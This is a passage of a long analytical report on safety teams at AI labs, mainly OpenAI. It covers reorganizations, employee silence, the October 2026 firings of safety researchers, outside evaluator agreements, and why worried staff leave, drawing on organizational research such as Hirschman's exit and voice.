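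The Preparedness team already lacked stable leadership. In 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from leading the team to working on AI reasoning (Fortune, 2025). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later gave up the role and became an intern on a healthcare team, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and had run the team for about five months when OpenAI moved him to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Someone that new to a company would find it hard to tell its most senior researchers that they can't release their model.

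People who count OpenAI's closed safety teams get different totals, partly because of the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains. Ftrain quotes a TechCrunch report that its job was to communicate the mission to the public and to employees. TNW calls it the successor to Superalignment, but seven people with that job could not have replaced a research team of about 25.

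| Date | Team | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI closes it and reassigns about 25 people | Kahn |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | OpenAI closes it after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns | TNW |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI closes it and moves seven people to other teams | Platformer |
| July 2026 | Safety teams generally | They start reporting to the vice president of research and safety | TNW |
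| Late July 2026 | Preparedness | OpenAI divides its work by subject but denies disbanding it | TNW |

Frequent reorganization causes problems even when each change makes sense. A researcher who gets a new manager every few months has to explain again why her unexplained result matters, and colleagues who find another unexplained result may forget whom to tell.

### Team structures at other labs

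Safety and capabilities careers overlap more at Anthropic. Tech Brew describes Dario Amodei as a former safety lead at OpenAI. Kaplan helped discover scaling laws, formulas that predict how much models improve with more computing power and data, and later took charge of Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. Leike joined the company within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. Anthropic's alignment researchers also test unfinished models while colleagues can still change the training.

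With this arrangement, a safety researcher doesn't have to explain to her bosses why alignment matters. But she may find it harder to judge a model she helped make, and she still faces commercial pressure despite her standing. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions, according to The New Indian Express. His note was too general to show which decisions he meant.

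Google DeepMind has divided its safety work partly by how far ahead each team looks. In 2024 Rohin Shah and two colleagues described one group that worked on the safety of the then-current Gemini models and another that studied the risks of AGI. The first group's deadlines and vocabulary are presumably closer to those of product engineers than the second group's are. Two safety researchers at the same company could easily disagree about which risks are worth discussing.

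At a lab with few safety staff, as former employees described xAI, there may be little open disagreement between safety and capabilities teams because few people are there to argue the safety side. It would be easy to mistake this for agreement.

These comparisons suggest that a company's culture can matter as much as a person's team. Pretraining researchers do similar work everywhere, but those at Anthropic have a chief executive who talks openly about catastrophe. A capabilities researcher there might well sound more alarmed than a safety researcher at another lab who tests for abuse and fraud.

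### Whether to separate them

A separate safety team can criticize a model without criticizing its own manager's project. It can also spend a year on a problem that no product has yet, which would be difficult for someone whose team has a launch coming up. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* argues for such a team as a counterweight to the people who want models to be smarter and faster. Making one team responsible for the overall judgment also makes it clear whom to blame if that judgment was wrong.

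People can ignore a separate safety team. Farrow and Marantz reported that Microsoft released an early version of OpenAI's technology in India without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them the requirement "was kind of completely ignored." In February 2024, when employees learned from the press about Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips, he insisted at a meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in." Leike messaged him asking him not to imply falsely that the teams had approved the plan. Other staff could easily mistake informing a safety team for getting its consent.

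Mixed teams let safety researchers object before the important choices are final. They also give everyone the same facts. If an engineer sits beside a safety researcher, both will see the three bad transcripts and learn how much work went into removing the other nine. This could bring their opinions closer, as discussion did in the experiments on groups with two opposed camps.

One safety researcher among nine engineers faces much the same pressure to agree as the volunteer in Asch's conformity experiment, except that her colleagues also influence her performance review. Asch's volunteers conformed much less when they had a single ally, so a lab that embeds safety staff in engineering teams would probably do better to place them in pairs.

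TNW fairly pointed out in OpenAI's defense that the company could still slow a major project after dividing up Preparedness. In early August 2026, it slowed work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so it is hard to know whether the new structure worked or a few senior people happened to be worried.

A company could also have safety researchers work beside the people who train a model, while a different group decides whether the model is ready to launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a partial example. It reviews the risks of new models, but it only advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision. Where safety researchers work within the company probably matters less than whether anyone outside the launch team can delay a launch.

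### What surveys show by affiliation

Surveys are of little use for measuring the gap between the teams. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organizations including OpenAI and DeepMind. He received 44 replies. The typical respondent saw a 20 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The typical estimate was 30 percent for the same outcome resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

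Those numbers are high, but Bensinger chose to poll people who already studied the problem. He didn't poll their colleagues in pretraining, so his results can't show whether safety staff were more worried than their coworkers. Comparisons between employers aren't very reliable either, with only 44 people spread over half a dozen organizations. "Drastically worse" also includes outcomes well short of extinction.

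In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, such as hiring outsiders to audit their models. Of the 51 who replied, nearly all supported the main safety practices. Respondents from the labs agreed with the statements more, on average, than those from universities and civil society.

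This result is some evidence against the view that working at a lab makes people complacent. But the survey asked about practices, and a person can support audits while thinking that catastrophe is very unlikely. The lab respondents may also have worked on safety or policy, in which case their answers would not tell us much about engineers. Field's larger 2025 survey better explains why experts disagree. It found that some saw AI as a tool people can control and others saw it as an agent they might not be able to control, but it did not group respondents by lab team.

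When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it had an unusual chance to learn why those researchers were worried about AI risk. Those who moved to product teams should have become calmer over the next year or two if safety work had caused their worry, but their views should have changed much less if they had chosen the work because they were already worried. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether their views changed.

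### Capabilities staff who are worried

Capabilities staff sometimes sound as alarmed as anyone in safety. In February 2026 Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." He asked what would be left for humans to do once AI became "overly good" and disrupted everything, and said this was a matter of when. The New Indian Express presented the post alongside Sharma's resignation. But Pham didn't mention extinction, and his question suggests he was thinking about the loss of work and purpose, which isn't what most safety researchers mean by an existential threat.

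Even so, the word "finally" suggests that Pham became more worried as the models improved, and the people who build the models see those improvements first. A safety researcher may have been persuaded of the danger years ago by an essay, whereas an engineer may start to take it seriously when a model does the engineer's own job better. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that September with a warning about extinction, had worked on pretraining.

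Many of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" probably worked outside safety. The Superalignment team had only about 25 people when OpenAI closed it. The company always had safety researchers on other teams and has hired more since, but there would have to be a great many of them to account for most of the signatures.

Safety staff also disagree with one another. In the week that Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial." They had led the same team and faced the same shortage of chips, so their team doesn't explain why their statements differed. Sutskever may have been more worried than he sounded, because departing employees had financial reasons to be polite.

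## What it costs an employee to speak, and how silence follows

Sutskever was already leaving when he praised OpenAI. People who stay have more reasons to be careful, because they will keep working with the same managers and colleagues. In 2000, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organizational silence" for staff widely withholding concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or harmful to them. They wanted to explain how most of a company's employees can know about a problem while nobody tells the executives.

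### Futility and danger

Morrison and Milliken traced silence to managers who fear criticism and who assume that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. Such managers tend to make decisions among themselves and react badly to unwelcome news. Many employees come to believe that raising a problem is pointless or dangerous, and they can learn this from colleagues' stories without ever having complained themselves. These beliefs are then hard to correct, because when people stop objecting, employees don't get to see an objection succeed.

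In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, none of them chosen for any connection with AI. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) could recall an important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Twelve feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking would achieve nothing, and nine feared punishment. The percentage is high partly because one silence in a whole career was enough to count, so the reasons are more useful. These employees worried about their reputations at least as much as about their jobs, though with so few people the exact order of the reasons could easily be chance.

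Some OpenAI staff had reason to think that complaining was futile. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said that employees had raised worries about weak security with top leaders and the board. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. In August 2026, according to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. But an employee who had complained in 2022 would have had little reason to conclude from a change four years later that complaining works.

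In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson treated psychological safety as a belief that a whole team shares. In earlier hospital research, she had found that units with better-rated leaders recorded more medication errors, and she concluded that nurses there were more willing to report them. Comparing AI labs is difficult for the same reason, because the number of known problems depends partly on how willing staff are to speak up. Most of the known disputes about speaking up come from OpenAI, which may mean that it treats critics worse than other labs do, or that its staff have felt freer to argue in public.

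### Dismissal

In December 2020, Google and Timnit Gebru disagreed about whether it had dismissed her. Gebru co-led a Google team on AI ethics and had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied with a list of conditions and wrote that she would work out a date to leave if Google couldn't meet them.

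Gebru says Google fired her. She was on vacation when she learned that the company had accepted, with immediate effect, a resignation she says she never submitted. Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had sent it for review a day before their deadline. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru expressed a sense of futility, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

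Gebru's paper was not about catastrophic risk, and more than 2,000 Google employees spoke out by signing a protest. Two months later, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

OpenAI gave a similar reason, alleged leaks, for firing the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had investigated internally before the firings, but that nobody outside knew what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that human resources had warned him over a memo he wrote after a security incident. The memo criticized the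 company's security, and he had shared it with board members. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI maintained that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

Safety researchers need to consult outsiders more than most employees do, because few people at any one company can check their work. A lab that enforced its confidentiality rules equally would probably still catch more safety researchers than product engineers. When a lab accuses a critic of mishandling information, it may be enforcing those rules honestly or using them as an excuse. Telling which would require knowing how the lab treats uncritical employees who do the same thing, and no lab publishes that.

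### Equity and legal threats

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. She reported that those who refused could lose all their vested equity, which is stock, or a stock-like stake in profits, that an employee has already earned by staying long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

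Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. OpenAI withdrew the terms and released former employees from their promises, except where the promise bound both sides. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

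If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat to do so cost former staff no money. But an employee deciding whether to sign couldn't know that the company wouldn't carry out the threat, so it could still keep them quiet. Because of the secrecy clause, a colleague who saw people leave without complaint could have concluded that they had nothing to complain about. Polite farewells from before May 2024 are therefore poor evidence of what departing staff thought.

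The withdrawal removed the threat to vested equity, but someone who loses her job still loses her unvested equity. Employees also remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and the cost of defending a lawsuit could frighten even someone who expects to win. Whistleblower laws cover some disclosures, but an engineer would need a lawyer to tell her which ones.

In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the company on X under his own name for its use of legal pressure against outside critics, and acknowledged that he might be putting his career at risk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, had described how a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages. OpenAI linked the request to its lawsuit with Musk and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

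Achiam kept his job after the post. OpenAI closed his team four months later and made him chief futurist, but there is no public evidence that the post influenced either decision. Still, even Achiam, whose job was to promote the company's mission, thought that a fairly mild rebuke might ruin him. A junior engineer who read the post could have concluded that such criticism was safe because Achiam kept his job, or that it was unsafe because he had worried about the consequences.

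### Access and approval

Many safety researchers work at a lab mainly because they can study models nobody else has. An employee who is dropped from the relevant meetings and chat channels loses this advantage but keeps her salary. Managers can then answer her objections by saying, correctly, that she doesn't have all the facts.

Labs also have legitimate reasons to restrict information. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many of its projects. If OpenAI restricts that access, it will be harder to spy on, but fewer employees will be able to notice faults in projects they don't work on.

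Staff can't object to plans they have never heard of, either. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global risks, complains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI in a way that made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object.

Colleagues' disapproval is harder to document than a firing, but it may matter more if lab staff resemble the 40 people in the interview study. Being called a "doomer" is one form of it. Money could be another reason for disapproval, since a researcher who tells a newspaper that her company is reckless may make her teammates' shares less valuable. She may also live with one of those teammates.

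### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after investigating a leak. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that a new technique made the Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI announced an internal investigation. According to Balesni, its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. A week after examining their phones, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them, Hindustan Times reported. Greenblatt denies that he was the source.

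All three had been pressing the company on safety. Korbak had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and argued that METR needed more access for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it. Wang had signed the petition for an international slowdown and coined the word "pacing", which its organizers used.

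They have described what OpenAI told them in posts, interviews and their open letter of October 8:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
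| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

The three wrote that they had never leaked to The Information, and that the story had harmed their efforts to get companies to cooperate. They also mentioned rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Korbak and Balesni both believe they lost their jobs because of their safety work. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Balesni calling the stated reason "pretextual."

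OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that critical debates about safety happened there every day (full statement in The Indian Express, 2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. A spokeswoman had also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the sole reason for the firings. She had said that Wang's access to the email account was not in itself a problem.

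The company has not publicly identified the information or the breach of trust. Outsiders can't tell whether the offense was serious, whether the three know what it was, or whether colleagues have done the same and kept their jobs. Wiblin thinks the different explanations, delivered at the same hour, make the official reasons look like pretexts, but a single leak investigation that turned up three unrelated violations could also explain them. OpenAI's denial doesn't fully settle the matter even if it is true, because a company can fire someone for a real violation that it would have forgiven in an employee who caused less trouble.

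OpenAI also announced that it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to bring in outside safety auditors, keep models monitorable and support open discussion with outside experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, pointed out that the company would have expressed strong support whether or not it meant it.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman seeking the missing facts, with 11 sets of questions that included what information the three had shared and with whom. They asked for answers by November 13, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter also repeated an older complaint that two employees had reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging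 Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and been told that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time.

California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the company has an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The suit concerns incidents with OpenAI's models, but it might produce internal documents that show how managers treated warnings from staff.

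### How an unexplained dismissal changes behavior

Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next." OpenAI denies that it meant this. But a careful employee could still say less, even if she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

Suppose an engineer with $2 million in unvested stock wants to tell an outside evaluator about a gap in the monitoring of a new model. Before the firings, she put the chance that this would cost her the job at 0.1 percent, an expected loss of $2,000. Afterward, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that OpenAI's account is honest, in which case her risk is unchanged. If the account is false, she puts the risk at 5 percent. Her overall estimate is now

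0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% ≈ 1.6%

and her expected loss is about $31,000. She believes the company, on balance, and the cost of speaking has still risen about sixteenfold. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a small chance of retaliation carries a much larger risk than the one she assumed before.

An employee also doesn't know what to avoid. OpenAI hasn't said what the offense was, and it might have been a Signal chat, a conversation with METR or a shared draft, so the safe course is to give up all of them. If OpenAI had announced that someone gave a particular file to a journalist, she could keep her files to herself and otherwise carry on as before. Her manager may never notice the change, since people rarely report that they decided not to have a conversation.

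Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to disclose the offense. He also notes that it told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it had fired him for, and that this made the company look worse. But a lab can explain its rules without discussing a particular employee. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" that autumn, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An engineer there can check the rule before a conversation. The three researchers asked OpenAI for the same sort of guidance.

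On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, though the three had feared it would abandon outside evaluators. The terms may not reassure a nervous employee. If someone not on a list of approved staff contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but an engineer who isn't on the list still can't discuss anything substantive with Apollo without her employer's knowledge.

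Even what approved staff tell Apollo may stay out of its reports. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish a finding based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm it. This rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives employees less reason to risk talking.

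It is still unclear whether the firings have silenced anyone, because the reports of frightened colleagues come from the three researchers. Mowshowitz observed soon after the firings that nobody at OpenAI had commented on them. Their silence could reflect fear or an ordinary reluctance to discuss why colleagues lost their jobs.

### Staff who speak anyway

Lab employees criticize their companies in public far more than research on employee silence would suggest. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote on X that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Few banks or oil companies would tolerate such posts from their staff. The posts support the three researchers' statement that open disagreement had been normal at OpenAI.

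Speaking up sometimes works. Wiblin argues that pressure from staff and outsiders has changed companies' behavior remarkably for the modest effort involved, because many people inside want to do the right thing and because executives fear that employees who come to see their company as the villain will leave. He is urging his audience to apply such pressure, so he has reason to stress its successes. The threat of leaving also works best for people whom a lab would struggle to replace, and most of the staff who criticize their employers by name are experienced researchers who could work elsewhere.

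The public posts are also about AI in general, or about the company's overall direction. An employee can give her probability of extinction without revealing anything confidential, but describing a specific fault in an unreleased model would break her agreement. OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni, and both say the reason it gave them was how they had communicated with outside experts, who are best placed to judge whether a specific fault is dangerous.

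## What changes when the most worried employees leave

An employee who finds it too risky or pointless to object can quit instead. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a declining organization "exit" and trying to improve it by complaining "voice." Loyalty makes people put off leaving, and he expected loyal members to complain more in the meantime. In a workplace, however, managers may treat critics as disloyal, so a devoted employee may keep quiet.

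Hirschman gives the example of a public school that gets worse. The parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. In a reprinted passage, Hirschman (1994) describes voice as "fatally weakened" when an organization's most valuable members leave. Something similar could happen at a lab if the staff who worry most about AI risk leave first.

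### How departures change the average

Suppose a lab has 100 employees. Twenty put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent and 80 put it at 5 percent, so the average estimate is

(20 × 40% + 80 × 5%) / 100 = 12%

If ten of the worried employees leave, the average falls to

(10 × 40% + 80 × 5%) / 90 ≈ 8.9%

The worried share of the staff has dropped from 20 to 11 percent, and nobody has changed their mind.

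The ten worried employees who stay also have fewer allies. If the lab assigned people to teams of six at random, the departures would raise the chance that a worried employee has no worried teammate from about 34 percent to about 58 percent. Asch's experiments suggest that some of those without an ally may stop mentioning their estimates. Colleagues who hear only low estimates may take them as evidence and lower their own, so the departures may change what people believe as well as who works there.

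Hiring also changes the mix of opinions at a growing lab. The table shows what happens if the lab in the example then hires 200 people.

| Stage | Staff | Worried share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 100 | 20% | 12% |
| After ten worried employees leave | 90 | 11% | 8.9% |
| After hiring 200 people, one in five of them worried | 290 | 17% | 11% |
| After hiring 200 people, one in twenty of them worried | 290 | 7% | 7.4% |

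Organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organizations attract and select people who resemble their existing staff, and that those who don't fit in leave, so employees become more alike over time. In *Do the People Make the Place?*, Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025) found that only one of the 321 published studies that based hypotheses on this theory had tested it directly. Several studies also found that more uniform organizations performed better, although the theory predicts the opposite. A lab could therefore become more uniform without seeing any sign of trouble in its results.

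### The group that founded Anthropic

The first large departure of this kind came in 2020 and 2021, when a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that the founders cited concerns about governance. According to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, one of them, Benjamin Mann, later told a podcast that they had felt safety wasn't OpenAI's priority when it counted. Some reports claim that members of the group first tried to push Altman out over safety, which Anthropic disputes. The founders' accounts help sell Anthropic as the careful lab, so they aren't neutral evidence about OpenAI.

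OpenAI lost senior people as well as worried ones, and senior people can raise objections that a new engineer would keep to herself. The company's February 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2 credited seven people. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark left for Anthropic. Sutskever, Brundage and Jeffrey Wu left in 2024, and by the end of that October only Alec Radford remained of the seven.

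OpenAI still had employees who worried about AI risk after some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Kokotajlo joined in 2022, and the company set up its Superalignment team in 2023. Nobody has published OpenAI employees' estimates of AI risk from before and after the departures, so the effect on opinion there is unknown.

### The departures of 2024

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. That August, he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who had left included Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that he thought people were "individually giving up," but acknowledged that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. He was also estimating from outside the company, though he still had friends there.

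Growth reduced this group's share of OpenAI's staff about as much as the departures did. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 by October 2024. If all 30 members of the group had stayed, their share would still have fallen from 3.9 percent to 1.8 percent. The 16 who remained made up 0.9 percent. These figures leave out new safety hires and worried people on other teams, but they suggest that the exits barely changed the average opinion across the company and mattered mainly in the meetings where those researchers would have spoken.

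Kokotajlo thought majority opinion and incentives determined which views seemed reasonable at a lab. He told Goldman it was therefore unsurprising when companies concluded that humanity would benefit if they won the race to AGI. He had considered leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and regretted that he hadn't. His delay could be an example of loyalty in Hirschman's sense, though he also had a lot of equity at stake.

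Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he says he left because the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him, he wanted to be more independent, and he had done much of what he came to do. He thought no frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find that controversial. He still advised most people to work at OpenAI if they could.

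Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, offered a more mundane explanation for Brundage's departure. OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years as it hired more senior policy staff, and its new chief economist was taking over his economic research team. Meyer suggested that this may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment.

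In his farewell message, Brundage wrote that some colleagues had told him they were sad to lose someone who was often willing to raise concerns. He thought people almost always overestimated the downsides of doing so, and told them they had an obligation to speak up. If colleagues had relied on him to ask awkward questions, his departure reduced dissent by more than the loss of one person suggests.

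Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left the next month. She told colleagues she was unsettled by changes over the past year and by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture," as quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. She linked her decision to Brundage's departure and the closure of his team, and she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for her kind of policy research. Her account suggests that each departure can make the next one more likely, an effect missing from the example in which ten of 100 employees leave. If so, a lab could lose most of its worried staff after a few of them go.

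TweakTown inferred that OpenAI's safety policies fell short of her standards, but noted that she had not said so directly. In her message, she asked colleagues to consider that their approach to safety might not be enough for far more powerful systems. This is a worry about catastrophe, but it is milder than the headline suggested.

### February 2026, and why people said they left

Several people left frontier labs in one week of February 2026 and gave reasons that had little in common. But Tech Brew's *One exit after another* described their departures as part of a pattern of people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethical concerns.

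Sharma, the safeguards researcher who left Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, only one of which was AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that he never specified why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and she feared that a business built on advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to manipulate them. Her objection was serious, but an employee could share it and still think the risk of an AI catastrophe is close to zero.

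Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week with friendly messages, though Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Around the same time, the press reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, but even if OpenAI fired her for that, the dispute wasn't about extinction.

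The table groups some of the best-known departures by the reasons people gave at the time or soon after. El Observador is the source for Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo and Caitlin Kalinowski, and Meyer is the source for Suchir Balaji.

| Who left | When | Lab | Stated reason | About catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 2020–2021 | OpenAI | Governance and the priority given to safety | Partly |
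| Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI | Lost confidence that its leaders would act responsibly around the arrival of AGI | Yes |
| Balaji | August 2024 | OpenAI | Copyright, and chatbots' harm to society | No |
| Brundage | October 2024 | OpenAI | Freedom to publish and independence | Partly |
| Ngo | November 2024 | OpenAI | Found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world | Unclear |
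| Campbell | November 2024 | OpenAI | Changed culture, no place for her work | Partly |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | Pressure to set values aside, a world in several crises | Partly |
| Hitzig | February 2026 | OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| Kalinowski | March 2026 | OpenAI | Surveillance and autonomous weapons in a Pentagon deal | Not directly |

Some people's reasons for leaving are hard to classify even when they explain them. One former OpenAI employee wrote on a forum that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies had not. Counting every such exit as a protest over extinction risk will make it seem that fewer worried people remain at the labs than actually do.

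### When leaving makes dissent louder

Departures don't always weaken dissent. In the passage reprinted in 1994, Hirschman wrote that the hippies' exit from American society was so spectacular that it was "closer to voice." A public resignation from a lab can work the same way. Brundage expected to be more persuasive outside OpenAI, because people often dismiss the industry's warnings about rapid progress as hype. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged when Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, but that chief executives' calls for a slowdown drove it higher.

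Leaving can also embolden the people who stay. Hirschman at first treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in 1993 he acknowledged that they had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989, when the flight of so many citizens led others who wanted to stay to demonstrate. Lab employees might likewise press their managers harder after a resignation, knowing that the company fears losing more staff. But a former employee no longer attends internal meetings or sees unreleased models, and Brundage accepted that he would lose access to some information. After a resignation, colleagues at the lab could therefore hear less about the danger even as the public hears more.

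### A rival with different norms

Worried people who leave one lab often go to another. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and at Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025), citing a venture capital firm's report. The report didn't cover what these engineers thought about risk, and many may have moved for money or better prospects. If the ratios compare raw numbers, they are also partly due to Anthropic having fewer employees to lose.

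In the example, if the ten worried employees join a rival, the average level of worry across the two companies doesn't change. Staff at the first lab become less worried on average, and staff at the second become more worried. The move may be worthwhile if the rival gives them frontier models to study and its success shows other companies that caution can be profitable. But an attractive rival also gives worried staff at the first lab less reason to stay and argue, a drawback that nobody at the rival will notice.

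### Ordinary turnover

Many people who leave technology companies have no quarrel with their employer. SignalFire (2025), the source of those ratios, found that OpenAI had kept 67 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, about the same as Meta's 64 percent but lower than DeepMind's 78 and Anthropic's 80. Brundage co-wrote four papers in 2019 and 2020 with a total of 29 authors at OpenAI, though some may be counted more than once. Only five were still there when he left, and the others are unlikely to have all resigned in protest.

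Still, ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain all of the departures in 2024. If OpenAI normally lost a third of its staff in a year, as SignalFire's figure roughly suggests, about seven of its 30 AGI safety staff would have left by late August. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 did. The difference could mean that worried people left faster than others, but OpenAI had also closed the team where many of them worked. Some would probably have left because of that, whatever they thought about extinction.

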